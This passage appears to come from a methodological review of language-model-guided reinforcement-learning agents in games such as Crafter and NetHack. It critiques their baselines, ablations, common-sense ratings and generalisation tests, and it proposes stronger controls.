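| | Causal-aware LLMs | Yes | 13.2 ± 1.5 | 10.3 |
| | PPO | No | 11.3 ± 1.2 | 9.5 |
| Craftax-Classic, 5 million steps | SGRL | Yes | 33.8 ± 1.5 | 13.0 |
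| | AdaRefiner | Yes | 28.5 ± 2.3 | 12.3 |
| | ELLM | Yes | 28.4 ± 2.5 | 12.2 |
| | PPO | No | 24.8 ± 5.7 | 11.9 |

The Crafter figures come from *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*. PPO scores 11.3 there, more than twice its score in AdaRefiner's paper, and AdaRefiner's lead over it shrinks from 11.2 points to 3. AdaRefiner used the small model Qwen3-8B instead of GPT-4 in this comparison, which probably lowered its score, but that score fell by only 1.5 points, so most of the narrowing comes from PPO's higher score.

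The choice of neural network also mattered more than the language model. SGA-ACR processes images with a ResNet, a deeper network than plain PPO's, so its matched baseline is PPO with a ResNet. Changing the network raised PPO's score by 3.6 points. Adding the language model, the game's rules and the extra rewards raised it by another 2.7. A reader who compared SGA-ACR with plain PPO would credit the guidance with all 6.3 points, although more than half came from the network.

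The reported advantage over PPO with a ResNet is 13.5 per cent, which matches the average of an 18 per cent relative gain in score and a 9 per cent gain in reward. DreamerV3 did best at 1 million steps by reward alone.

Qi and colleagues averaged results over five runs on Craftax-Classic. SGRL beat PPO by 9 points, or about 3.4 standard errors. AdaRefiner and ELLM beat PPO by less than 4 points, or about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance because PPO's results varied so much between runs. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages AdaRefiner and ELLM, because they queried the language model less often than usual.

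The table leaves out Achievement Distillation, a stronger agent that uses no language model. Liu and colleagues name it as the strongest baseline for their guided agent, DLLM, in Crafter, and report that DLLM beat it by 21.1 per cent. Achievement Distillation comes from a 2023 paper by Moon and colleagues, *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*. SGA-ACR's developers found the ResNet version of PPO in the same paper and included it in their table.

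Dynalang, by Lin and colleagues, is the comparison agent most similar to DLLM. Both learn a world model that predicts images and text, but no language model suggests goals to Dynalang. In HomeGrid, a simulated home, Dynalang was the strongest baseline, and DLLM beat it by 27.7 per cent. Because both agents read text, this result is better evidence for the value of the suggested goals than DLLM's lead over Achievement Distillation, which learns in a completely different way.

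Agents trained for the same number of steps can also take very different amounts of time. Qi and colleagues' PPO ran about seven times as fast as SGRL, so in the time SGRL took for 5 million steps, PPO could have taken more than 36 million. Comparing agents at equal steps is right for a robot that wears out as it practises, but in a fast simulator a researcher might reasonably prefer to let PPO run for longer.

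Counting the guided agent's training steps can also leave out experience that it used indirectly. The messages that Llama 2 judged for Motif came from agents that Klissarov and colleagues had trained for a billion steps. They tested whether Motif needed such competent play by removing messages from the better episodes. Performance barely changed until only a few tens of thousands of the 500,000 message pairs remained, so Motif's success doesn't seem to depend on recordings of good play.

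### What a strong no-language agent shows

A high score is evidence that guidance gave an agent common sense only if an agent without guidance would be unlikely to reach it. AdaRefiner's score of 28.2 per cent looked very unlikely for PPO when the only PPO figure beside it was 4.6. PPO has since averaged 24.8 on a copy of the same game after the same number of steps, which makes 28.2 look much less unlikely. AdaRefiner may still behave sensibly, but its score is now only weak evidence that it does.

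With enough practice and help, the CrafterDojo expert achieved a near-perfect score without a language model. A guided agent's score therefore has to be compared with the scores of agents that had similar practice and information but no language model.

A tie in score wouldn't show that the language model contributed nothing, though, because agents with equal scores can treat danger very differently.

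### Removing one part at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and train it again. Zhang and Lu did this with AdaRefiner, using 5 million steps for each version:

| Version of AdaRefiner | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete, with GPT-4 | 28.2 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | 23.4 ± 2.2 |
| Comprehension score reduced to 0 or 1 | 18.7 ± 2.4 |
| No comprehension score | 13.4 ± 1.9 |
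| No adapter | 9.6 ± 1.7 |
| No reinforcement learning, GPT-4 in both roles | 7.5 ± 0.8 |

The most revealing version is the one without the adapter, a small model that sums up the agent's situation and progress for GPT-4. GPT-4 still suggests subgoals and has the same everyday knowledge, but the score falls by two thirds. That knowledge was clearly not enough by itself, and something about the adapter made the difference.

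Zhang and Lu conclude that the adapter helps GPT-4 understand the agent. That may be right, but the score of 9.6 is suspiciously low, since plain PPO reached 11.3 in the SGA-ACR comparison after only a fifth of the training. Either unadapted advice from GPT-4 made the agent worse than no advice, or AdaRefiner's version of PPO was already weak. Advice could do harm if, for example, its wording changed so often that the policy couldn't learn what the embeddings meant. Running AdaRefiner's own PPO for 5 million steps without a language model would show which explanation is right, but that is the one version missing from the table.

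The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also changes two things at once. Zhang and Lu asked GPT-3.5 for subgoals every 10 steps and GPT-4 every 20, so the 4.8-point difference reflects both the model and how often it gave advice. If more frequent advice helps, the gap due to the model alone is larger than 4.8 points.

SGA-ACR's ablations come closest to separating everyday knowledge from game knowledge. Removing the facts extracted from Crafter's paper and code lowered the score after 1 million steps from 17.6 to 13.1 per cent, below the 14.9 per cent that PPO with a ResNet scored without a language model. Qwen3-8B's plans therefore gave the agent no visible advantage when the model relied only on what it already knew. This suggests that SGA-ACR's gain came mostly from the extracted game rules, though a larger model might help more without them.

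The same study tried models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. SGA-ACR performed about equally well with all of them, while AdaRefiner and Causal-aware LLMs improved as the model grew. This fits the other result, because a more knowledgeable model helps an agent little if its planner can look up the rules instead of having to work them out.

Motif improved with larger models too. When Klissarov and colleagues used the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 to judge the messages, agents trained to reach the third level of NetHack's dungeon succeeded more often with the larger versions. In early experiments with ELLM, Du and colleagues also found that smaller versions of GPT-3 led to worse performance. These results are good evidence that the quality of the language model's answers matters. But larger models contain more knowledge of both everyday life and NetHack, so the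 results don't show which kind of knowledge helped the agents.

Klissarov and colleagues' prompt with no game hints has the same limitation. Motif performs well with it, so the experimenters' hints can't fully explain the method's success. However, the prompt includes the name NetHack and an instruction to describe what the model knows about the game and its goal before judging anything. When Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 a similar question directly, it described the game accurately, including the magic amulet that the player has to retrieve. The prompt therefore encourages the model to use memorised game knowledge. A prompt that described "an exploration game" without naming NetHack would be a stricter test.

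Motif also has a baseline with no equivalent in the other systems here. In this version, called "Motif w/o LLM", every message has a value of 1, so the agent earns reward for the same kind of event without any judgment of which events are good. It was not competitive with Motif. More frequent reward can't explain Motif's advantage, because Motif sets the reward for the lower-scoring half of messages to zero and so rewards fewer events. Llama 2's selection of which messages to reward therefore mattered.

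Some components unrelated to language turned out to be essential. ELLM explored poorly without its novelty filter, which deletes goals the agent has already reached. Motif failed in much the same way without its message counts. Llama 2 rated picking up armour and weapons favourably, so the agent kept seeking them in endless loops, even though it had no action for using them. In SGA-ACR, rewarding a subgoal every time the agent achieved it gave a lower score (15.5 per cent) than giving no extra reward (16.1 per cent).

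Even sensible advice can evidently produce useless behaviour if the agent can keep earning reward by following the same suggestion. A baseline should therefore have the same filter against repetition as the language-model agent. ELLM's Novelty agent has one and still unlocked fewer than three achievements, so the filter alone can't explain ELLM's success, although it was necessary.

### Goals that were already in the prompt

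The seven example goals in ELLM's prompt are eat plant, chop tree, attack skeleton, drink water, chop grass, attack cow and place plant. The agent earned reward for 21 different actions during training. Ten of these were good, and six of those ten were among the examples.

The overlap is smaller by other counts. The prompt's examples make up 7 of the 15 good actions that Codex suggested and 7 of all 51 actions it suggested. Codex clearly did more than copy the examples, but most of its additions were bad suggestions, and only four of the good actions that earned the agent reward came from outside the prompt.

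The seven examples also closely match seven of Crafter's 22 achievements, and ELLM unlocked about six per episode. Du and colleagues mention that ELLM agents typically learned to place a table, which is not among the examples, so the achievements ELLM unlocked can't all be among those seven. Even so, an agent that practised only the seven goals in the prompt might have done nearly as well as ELLM. Training one would take little compute, since it needs no language model, and it would give a direct estimate of what Codex added.

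Du and colleagues tried a second prompt with only two example goals instead of seven. Pretraining performance held up, which is evidence that Codex didn't merely repeat the examples.

The experiment, which Du and colleagues call preliminary, is inconclusive because the second prompt adds new hints, including the instruction to use knowledge of Minecraft. Taking the examples from an unrelated setting, such as a kitchen, would show Codex the format without revealing any useful goals.

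With the second prompt, the share of good suggestions fell by nearly half without harming exploration, which suggests that accuracy isn't what matters most in Crafter. Accuracy would matter more in a world where bad suggestions were dangerous.

### Controls that are still needed

To test whether the advice has to fit the situation, an experimenter could store the language model's suggested goals and shuffle them, so that the agent receives goals suggested for a different moment. The papers on ELLM, AdaRefiner, Motif and SGA-ACR report no such test. SGA-ACR has a "random plan" version, but it picks at random among three plans that the language model has just written for the current situation. All three may be sensible, so this tests how well the system chooses between plans. The random version scored 14.0 per cent, against 17.6 per cent for the complete system.

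If suggestions were shuffled across all situations, the agent would often be told to drink when there was no water. It would then earn less reward, which alone might explain a bad result. A better method is to swap suggestions between moments when the agent can see the same objects but is in a different condition. For example, a thirsty agent beside a lake and a cow might get the goals meant for a hungry agent, which it could still achieve. If agents trained this way learn to behave as sensibly as those given the right goals, then the language model's tailoring of goals to the agent's needs contributed nothing.

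A second control gives the agent random goals but rewards it as often as the guided agent is rewarded. ELLM's experiments include an agent called Uniform, which draws its goals at random from everything it can express. But Uniform also lacks the novelty filter, and ELLM itself failed without that filter, so a poor result for Uniform is weak evidence against random goals. Du and colleagues also did not try to match the frequency of reward.

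Matching the reward rate is not difficult. Suppose the guided agent earns a goal reward on 3 per cent of steps, and an agent with five random goals at a time earns one on 1 per cent. The experimenter can lengthen the random list to about 15 goals, measure again and adjust. This has to continue throughout training, because both rates change as the agents improve. The rewards should also be of similar size. For Motif, a simpler method is to randomly shuffle Llama 2's scores among the messages. The set of scores stays the same, but a high score no longer means that an event is good.

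The third control is a fixed practice order that a person writes by hand. ELLM's Oracle has a hand-written list of goals but no order, and a language model wrote the program that sets SGRL's order. The order seems important. When Qi and colleagues removed the priorities from SGRL's goals, its score after 10 million steps fell from 43.9 to 35.3 per cent. When they removed its restriction on actions instead, the score fell less, to 40.0 per cent.

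A person who has read Crafter's rules could write a similar order in an afternoon: stay fed, then collect wood, place a table, make a pickaxe, collect stone and so on. If an agent trained on that order matched SGRL, the result would show that the language model saved some work but that the benefit doesn't depend on it, at least in a game with only 22 achievements. It would not show that common sense is useless in guidance, because the person would have put some into the list.

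Finally, researchers should test the agent with the guidance removed. The studies of Motif and of the ELLM agents that never saw their goals in effect did this, because those policies receive no advice as they play. The AdaRefiner and SGA-ACR papers report no test without subgoals. Their policies have always received subgoals, so the experimenter would have to prepare them for the loss, for example by hiding the subgoals in a fifth of training episodes.

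MIRA offers partial evidence, from small grid-world puzzles instead of Crafter. Nourzad and Joe-Wong compared the MIRA agent, whose advice fades out during training, with a PPO agent that had the same network and settings. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice, the advice only sped up learning, and PPO eventually did about as well. In a harder puzzle with lava, MIRA learned to cross, but PPO, which had no advice, hardly ever succeeded within the training allowed.

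They also tested what happens when the advice gets worse late in training. In a puzzle about finding a key, they turned off the filter for unreliable suggestions and replaced the language model with one that gave less suitable answers. MIRA learned more slowly and its final performance was slightly lower, but it didn't collapse. The agent had evidently learned most of what it needed before the change, though the small loss suggests that the advice still had some influence.

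## Rating whether behaviour is sensible

A well-matched comparison agent can show how much a language model added to a score, but not whether either agent behaved sensibly. Testing that requires someone to define foolish behaviour and count how often it occurs. The ELLM and AdaRefiner studies both include such ratings, and the Motif study measures several behaviours related to common sense. These measures are more direct evidence than a game score, though each study lacks a comparison it needs.

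### Sensible suggestions and senseless rewards

Du and colleagues sorted the goals that Codex suggested in Crafter into four groups, and did the same for the goals that earned the agent reward. The groups include goals that lack common sense, such as "attack plant", goals that don't fit the situation, such as making a crafting table without any wood, and goals that are impossible in the game, such as placing lava. They repeated this for their alternative prompt, which has only two example goals.

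| Kind of goal | Main prompt: suggested (%) | Main prompt: rewarded (%) | Alternative prompt: suggested (%) | Alternative prompt: rewarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9 | 66.5 | 34.1 | 44.4 |
| Lacks common sense | 16.4 | 32.4 | 20.5 | 54.8 |
| Doesn't fit the situation | 13.6 | 1.1 | 21.0 | 0.8 |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0 | 0 | 24.5 | 0 |

With the main prompt, the share of goals without common sense was about twice as high among rewarded goals as among suggested ones. With the alternative prompt, more than half of the rewarded goals made no sense.

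Part of the rise is simple arithmetic. Impossible goals never earn reward, and goals that don't fit the situation rarely do. If both kinds dropped out and every remaining suggestion were equally likely to earn reward, the senseless share under the main prompt would be

16.4 / (16.4 + 64.9) = 20.2 per cent

That accounts for 3.8 points of a 16-point rise, less than a quarter. The same calculation for the alternative prompt gives 37.5 per cent, or about half of the rise.

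Du and colleagues only partly explain the rest. Since ELLM rewards mere attempts, an agent facing a plant can earn reward by attacking it. This explains how a senseless goal can earn reward, but not why senseless suggestions earned it more often than good ones. The table implies that they were about twice as likely to earn it (1.9 times as likely with the main prompt and 2.1 times with the alternative).

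Senseless goals may be easier to achieve. Grass is almost everywhere in Crafter, so "mine grass" takes one step, whereas an agent told to attack a skeleton has to reach one first. Sensible goals may also run out, because the agent achieves the easy ones early and the program deletes them for the rest of the episode. Or the reward may sometimes go to the wrong goal because two phrases sound alike. Du and colleagues didn't test these possibilities, but they could have by recording how often the agent had a chance to carry out each suggestion and how often it did.

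Some of the sorting is also debatable. Du and colleagues list "make diamond" as lacking common sense but "make wood" as impossible, although a player can't make either. This may be because the action list includes diamonds but not wood. An agent can therefore earn reward for trying to "make" a diamond it is facing, but never for trying to "make wood". Moving a few goals between these groups would change the size of the rise.

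The alternative prompt's many senseless rewards did not visibly harm exploration. A senseless goal earns reward only once per episode and may take a single step, so pursuing it barely affects the number of achievements. ELLM's agents can therefore learn many pointless behaviours and still cover more sensible ones than novelty-seeking agents do. The Novelty agent probably did worse on this measure, but Du and colleagues give no such breakdown for it.

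### Rating actions as well as advice

ELLM's figures describe goals, but Zhang and Lu also rated their trained agent's actions. They separated behaviour that departs significantly from ordinary human common sense from behaviour that the game makes impossible, and counted everything else as "reasonable". In 500 samples, 83.8 per cent of AdaRefiner's advice was reasonable, 12.8 per cent lacked common sense and 3.4 per cent was impossible. Of the agent's actions, 78.6 per cent were reasonable and 21.4 per cent lacked common sense.

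If the samples are independent of one another, the standard error of a proportion p is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for the actions is √(0.214 × 0.786 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. This gives a 95 per cent range of about 17.8 to 25.0 per cent for senseless actions. The range for senseless advice is 9.9 to 15.7 per cent.

Independence is a strong assumption, because an agent in trouble tends to stay in trouble for a while. Suppose that the samples came from 25 games, with 20 from each, and that two samples from the same game had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the 500 samples would give only as much information as about 104 independent ones. The range for senseless actions would widen to between 13.5 and 29.3 per cent. Even this wider range would leave out differences between training runs.

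The actions were rated 8.6 points less sensible than the advice. If the samples are independent, that gap is 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The policy may follow good advice imperfectly, but the two figures also count different things, since a set of subgoals lasts for 20 steps and an action lasts for one.

None of the actions were impossible, which is also odd, because a Crafter agent can choose "make iron pickaxe" when it has no iron, and nothing happens. Either the agent had learned to almost always avoid such choices, or the raters considered only actions that had some effect.

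The biggest problem is that Zhang and Lu didn't rate an agent without guidance. "Reasonable" is a leftover category, and much of what a Crafter player does is walk around, which is seldom foolish. A PPO agent with no language model might therefore reach a figure similar to AdaRefiner's 78.6 per cent. Zhang and Lu acknowledge that their assessment may be subjective, but believe it still shows AdaRefiner's general tendencies. They may be right, but the ratings can't show that the language models produced those tendencies.

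Zhang and Lu also describe two habits they noticed in recordings of the agent. At night it tended to place stones between itself and monsters, and it sometimes delayed building a table until it reached a resource-rich area. They write that these behaviours "are not observed or reported in other baselines", but Hafner had already reported that DreamerV2, which uses no language model, shut itself in with stones at night and blocked arrows with them. The expert agents that Park and colleagues trained without language guidance also block arrows with stones, and when their energy is low they build shelters on water to sleep in.

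Those agents trained for at least ten times AdaRefiner's 5 million steps, so guidance may have produced the habit sooner. To show this, Zhang and Lu would need to count how often a PPO agent does the same thing after 5 million steps.

A change to the reward can also make an agent more careful. Park and colleagues subtracted 10 from the reward whenever an agent died, and their expert lived longer and scored higher as a result. Without the penalty, it ended its episodes early once it had no more achievements to unlock. Researchers who claim that a language model made an agent cautious should compare that agent with one that has a penalty for dying and no language model.

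### Debatable answer keys

Rating the language model's advice should be simpler in Housekeep, the simulated house, because people have already voted on where things belong. Du and colleagues compared an InstructGPT model's yes-or-no answers with those votes.

| Task | Misplaced objects | Right places accepted (%) | Wrong places rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peppermint, lamp, lantern, herring fillets, vase | 85.7 | 93.8 |
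| 2 | Lamp, sparkling water, plant, candle holder, mustard bottle | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| 3 | Pack of Pepsi cans, electric heater, helmet, golf ball, fruit snack | 50.0 | 94.0 |
| 4 | Chocolate, ramekin, pan, shredder, knife | 66.7 | 87.6 |

Du and colleagues found that some of the mistakes were reasonable answers. For example, the model put a vase on the living-room table and declined to put a pan in the living-room cabinet. Both answers conflict with the majority vote, but few people would call either a failure of common sense.

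A few such cases could change the results a lot, because the figures for right places seem to come from very few placements. 85.7 per cent is 6 out of 7, and 87.5 per cent is 7 out of 8. If those are the actual counts, changing the verdict on one placement would move the result by 12 to 14 percentage points. The low figure for task 3 may also be partly due to its objects, since a golf ball or an electric heater has no obvious right place.

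Despite the high rejection rates, many of the placements a model accepts could be wrong, because most places are wrong for any given object. Suppose a room offers 8 right placements and 80 wrong ones. A model with the accuracy shown for task 2 would accept 7 of the right ones and about 8 of the wrong ones, so more than half of the goals it set would be mistakes. Researchers should therefore report what share of accepted placements is right.

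### Survival, combat and the pet

Researchers can measure some behaviour without raters because the game records it. Klissarov and colleagues used such records to compare NetHack agents trained on the game's score, on Motif's reward, or on both. The score-trained agent hurried down into the dungeon. The agent trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and survived longer. The agent trained on both used its better fighting skills to go deeper, and died sooner as a result.

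Klissarov and colleagues describe the Motif-only agent's behaviour as closer to a human player's. Survival is a better sign of caution than a high score, but it also depends on how deep the agent goes. Deeper levels of the dungeon have more dangerous monsters, so an agent that stays near the top should live longer even if it handles each monster no better. A fairer comparison would use the death rate per fight for agents at the same depth and experience level.

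It is also unclear whether fighting more is a good sign. Klissarov and colleagues count extra kills in Motif's favour, while Zhang and Lu count avoiding combat in AdaRefiner's favour. Both could be right, depending on the player's health, weapons and chances of escape, which a kill count doesn't record.

The most striking result concerns the pet that accompanies the player and can help by killing monsters or picking things up. The score-trained agent killed its pet 99.4 per cent of the time, with a reported spread of ±0.63, while the agent with only Motif's reward did so 33.4 per cent of the time, ±25.14. The second spread is very wide, so different training runs probably produced quite different behaviour, but the 66-point gap between the agents is much larger. The comparison is also fair because every game starts with a pet.

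Killing the pet makes sense if only the score matters. The player earns points for it, and the pet can no longer kill monsters that the player could have killed for points. Most people wouldn't do it unless the game forced them to, and Klissarov and colleagues present Motif's lower rate of pet killing as evidence that its reward captures this intuition.

However, Motif's agent may have spared more pets simply because it had no incentive to kill them, while the score-trained agent did. Llama 2's choices put a message about kicking the kitten near the bottom of the ranking, but Motif sets low rewards to zero, so the agent receives no direct penalty for hurting its pet. Training an agent only on a novelty reward, which is also unrelated to points, would test this explanation. If that agent also killed its pet about a third of the time, the lower killing rate could not be credited to Llama 2's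 judgement.

The prompt can also reverse the preference. When Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat, a message about attacking the little dog rose sharply in the ranking. A rating of a guided agent is therefore partly a rating of the instructions the experimenters wrote.

### Counting foolish acts per opportunity

Raw counts of foolish behaviour favour agents that do very little, because an agent that never meets a monster can't fight one foolishly. Suppose the only mistake raters look for is approaching or attacking a monster when badly hurt and able to retreat. The numbers in this example are invented.

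| | Guided agent | No-language baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Steps played | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Times badly hurt near a monster, with a way out | 400 | 50 |
| Foolish responses | 60 | 20 |
| Foolish responses per opportunity | 15% | 40% |

Given the same kind of danger, the guided agent makes the mistake much less often than the baseline. It makes three times as many mistakes in total, but it explores caves, while the baseline seldom leaves the lakeside. The standard errors of the two rates are about 1.8 and 6.9 points, so the 25-point gap is roughly 3.5 standard errors, again assuming independence.

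The rate per opportunity can also mislead, because agents create many of their own opportunities. The guided agent in this example ended up badly hurt near a monster eight times as often as the baseline. It may have been taking sensible risks to find iron, or carelessly letting its health drop. Researchers should report how often each agent gets into danger as well as how it responds.

Better still, researchers can put both agents into the same saved situations. Crafter makes this fairly easy because they can read and change its full state. An agent with memory would first need to process the observations that led up to each situation, or it would face the danger with no information about what had just happened.

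In Hafner's figures, random play has a 93.6 per cent rate of waking up safely, compared with 73 per cent for experienced human players. Random play scores higher because a random agent keeps choosing the sleep action by chance, whereas a person may not bother to sleep in a short game. Waking up is therefore a poor sign of care unless researchers also know whether the player was tired and whether the place was safe.

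### A rating procedure

A study that avoided these problems could work as follows:

1. Define the situations and categories before anyone watches the agents. For each situation, specify what counts as an opportunity, which responses are foolish, and how many steps the agent has to respond.
2. Train each kind of agent several times, and record games from every run.
3. Use a program to find all the opportunities in the recordings. Draw clips from them at random, with no more than a few from any one game.
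4. Show raters only what the agent could see, including the steps leading up to the decision. Remove suggested goals and anything else that could identify the agent.
5. Mix together clips of the guided agent, a matched no-language baseline, random play and human players.
6. Have at least three people rate every clip separately, with "can't tell" as one of the options.
7. Report the rate of foolish responses for each situation, how far the raters agreed, and how much the training runs differed.

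The danger categories should cover several levels of health to show whether an agent gets more cautious as its health falls.

Park and colleagues have already built much of what the third step needs. Their recordings store the player's health, food, water and energy at every step, along with the positions of zombies, skeletons and arrows. They wrote 15 rules that label events such as fleeing from a monster, building a shelter or blocking an attack with a stone. The rules produced about 67 million labelled clips from 158 million steps. The rule for fleeing doesn't measure whether fleeing was wise, but it can be used to find the moments that people should look at.

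People are still needed to rate behaviour because the same action can be pointless or clever depending on the situation. About half of the actions recorded from Park and colleagues' experts were "do nothing". The experts were asleep for nearly half of these, and some of the others were deliberate, such as waiting beside a stone that blocked a skeleton's arrows. A rater who saw only the words "do nothing" would probably call the action a waste of time.

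Raw agreement between raters can look better than it is. Kappa, a form of which Kant and colleagues used for Housekeep, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters each call 90 per cent of clips sensible and agree on 86 per cent of all clips. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, by chance. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, which is low. The raters would need clearer categories before anyone could rely on their verdicts.

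Ordinary people sometimes do foolish things, and human play shows how often. Hafner's recordings of expert players are public and would be an easy place to start, but experts' play reflects game knowledge as well as common sense. Newcomers' play would better show what everyday knowledge can achieve by itself.

One group of human players may not be enough to judge whether behaviour is sensible. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), which compares how people and language-model agents change their decisions over repeated games, warns that human results can vary a great deal even with identical instructions. It treats its own human data as only an initial reference. Researchers should therefore report the spread among human players and not treat their average as the correct way to behave.

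### Separating success from knowledge

An agent can look foolish because it doesn't know its surroundings, but it can also succeed while knowing very little about them. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measure success and knowledge separately with a method called Task2Quiz. They test language-model agents in 30 text games of 3 to 20 rooms each.

A program chooses tasks that together take the agent past as many rooms and objects as possible. After doing the tasks, the agent answers questions about where objects are, how rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether things are open or locked. There are 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. A program also built the games, so it has a record of all the facts and can mark the answers without human raters or another language model.

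The program also checks whether the agent had a chance to learn each answer. If an apple is in the kitchen and the agent never went there, the correct response to a question about the apple is "non-answerable".

GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, completed 68.75 per cent of the tasks and answered 50.23 per cent of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, completed only 18.30 per cent of the tasks with the A-MEM memory system but answered 60.29 per cent of the questions correctly, the highest share in the study. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to how well an agent understands its environment.

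An agent can score higher on the quiz despite having learned far fewer facts about the game, because one that explores less faces more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable". Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions. The first has explored widely, so 80 of its questions are answerable. It gets 44 of those right, plus 8 of the other 20, and scores 52. The second has explored much less, so only 40 are answerable. It gets 16 of those right, plus 45 of the other 60, and scores 61.

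Liu and colleagues' breakdown suggests that this happened to some extent. On questions about directions and connections, models were often right because they answered "non-answerable". Recognising the limits of one's knowledge is valuable, but it doesn't show that a model knows how a game's locations connect. Qwen's higher total is therefore weak evidence that it understood the games better than GPT-5.1 did, and researchers who use the method should report correct "non-answerable" responses separately from other correct answers.

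Most guided agents can't take a quiz because their policies produce only actions, but an experimenter can test their behaviour instead. The experimenter could let an agent pass a lake, move it until the lake is out of sight, and then lower the agent's water level. If the agent heads back, it probably remembers the lake and knows what water is for. The experimenter would then repeat the test with the agent's water level left high, to check whether it returns simply out of a habit of retracing its steps.

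The check for unanswerable questions is useful here too. A thirsty agent that has never seen a lake isn't being foolish when it wanders, so raters should leave that case out of the count.

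## Testing guided agents on new worlds and tasks

Even a careful rating describes an agent only in the world where raters watched it. An agent that has met thousands of zombies may handle them well without any general grasp of danger. To learn whether it would behave sensibly somewhere unfamiliar, researchers have to change something after training. They have five main options, starting with the least demanding:

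1. New maps from the same generator change only the layout.
2. New numbers or appearances of objects change how common things are or how they look.
3. New tasks in the same world change what earns reward.
4. Simpler versions of the training task remove an obstacle or a moving part.
5. Another game changes nearly everything except what everyday knowledge covers.

Simpler versions of the game come late in this list because they can remove a cue the agent relied on, even though a person would find them easier.

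### Why new maps are a weak test

Many shortcuts that agents learn in training still work on new Crafter maps, because the new maps share the training maps' incidental features, such as how common each object is. Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* that ordinary maps have about 189 trees, 26 cows, 15 zombies and 9.5 skeletons each. With that many cows, an agent may never need to plan for food.

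Blüml and colleagues similarly argue that the variety of automatically generated levels in CoinRun and Procgen does not stop agents from learning the wrong rule.

Researchers still usually test guided agents on new maps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, built a successor to SGRL in which a model that reads both images and text suggests the goals. They trained this model on two million examples from play in Craftax-Classic, then tested the guided agent in the same game. It had the best success rate on 15 of the 22 achievements and the second best on the rest. This is a strong result for exploration, but the model and the agent were both trained and tested in the same kind of world, so the test could miss a shortcut that works only there.

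### Scarce cows and unfamiliar trees

In a 2022 study, Stanić and colleagues built 15 variants of Crafter, called CrafterOOD, to test how agents cope when objects look different or become more or less common. None of the agents had a language model, but the study is still useful because its changes are simple and anyone can repeat them with a guided agent.

Each agent trained for a million steps, and the training was repeated ten times. One was an ordinary PPO agent. Another, called object-centric, divides the image into patches and learns which ones to attend to.

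Common objects such as trees, cows and zombies came in four colour variants. The agent trained mostly or entirely with the first variant and was then tested on only the other three. The worlds also varied in difficulty, with more resources and fewer enemies in "easy" worlds and the reverse in "hard" ones. The easiest world had 100 cows and 3 zombies, while the hardest had 6 cows and 60 zombies.

The table gives Crafter scores in per cent, first in the training world and then in the test world.

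| Training world | Test world | PPO | Object-centric agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First colour 52%, others 16% each | Other three colours only | 9.9 → 10.0 | 9.6 → 10.6 |
| First colour 88%, others 4% each | Other three colours only | 10.1 → 9.1 | 10.5 → 9.4 |
| First colour 97%, others 1% each | Other three colours only | 10.5 → 7.3 | 10.3 → 9.3 |
| First colour only | Other three colours only | 10.5 → 7.3 | 11.1 → 8.0 |
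| Easy (×2) | Ordinary | 12.4 → 10.4 | 15.0 → 13.0 |
| Easy (×4) | Ordinary | 13.1 → 8.8 | 18.6 → 12.8 |
| Easy (×4) | Hard (×4) | 14.6 → 3.0 | 17.8 → 4.9 |

Modest variety in training was enough to protect both agents from the change of colour. But when each unfamiliar colour made up only 1 per cent of the objects, PPO did as badly as if it had never seen those colours. Stanić and colleagues observe that with entirely new colours, an agent has to rely on luck or on things that still look the same, such as water.

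ELLM's captioner reads object names directly from the game, so if researchers repeated the colour test with a guided agent, the captioner would still label a cow correctly whatever its colour. The guided agent could then beat an image-only baseline because it had the right label, even if the language model's knowledge didn't help. Researchers should give both agents the same captions or make the captioner work from the altered image.

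The drops in the number test can also mislead, because they can reflect the difficulty of the new world as well as poor generalisation. The right comparison is with an agent trained in the test world. The object-centric agent fell from 18.6 in the easiest world to 12.8 in the ordinary one, but the same kind of agent scored only about 11 when trained in the ordinary world, so training in the easiest world had helped. PPO's fall to 8.8 was a real shortfall, because PPO scored about 10.3 when trained in the ordinary world. Stanić and colleagues' results include no agent trained in the hardest world, so they can't show how much of the drop to 3.0 was due to poor generalisation and how much to the world's difficulty.

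In a world with 60 zombies, a sensible player might also stay near shelter and unlock fewer achievements, so researchers would again need to count foolish responses per opportunity.

### ELLM's seven Crafter tasks

Du and colleagues changed the task instead of the world. After their agents had practised without any reward from the game, they trained them on seven tasks:

- place a crafting table
- attack a cow
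- make a wood sword
- mine stone
- chop four trees, one after another
- collect water and then chop grass
- plant two plants in a row

Every method failed to mine stone when the reward came only at the end, so Du and colleagues also rewarded the steps along the way.

Fine-tuning is meant to reuse an agent's skills by continuing to train its network on the new task's reward. In Crafter, this worked badly for every kind of pretrained agent. Early in fine-tuning, agents often unlearned everything useful, including how to move around and interact with objects.

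Du and colleagues suspect that the change in rewards caused this. Their agents use a deep Q-network, which estimates the return from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. As a made-up example, suppose the network has learned to estimate a return of 4 for walking towards a tree and 1 for standing still. The new task gives no reward until the agent has placed a table. Walking to a tree now brings much less than 4, so training lowers that estimate. If it drops below 1 before the agent has placed a table, the agent will usually stand still instead.

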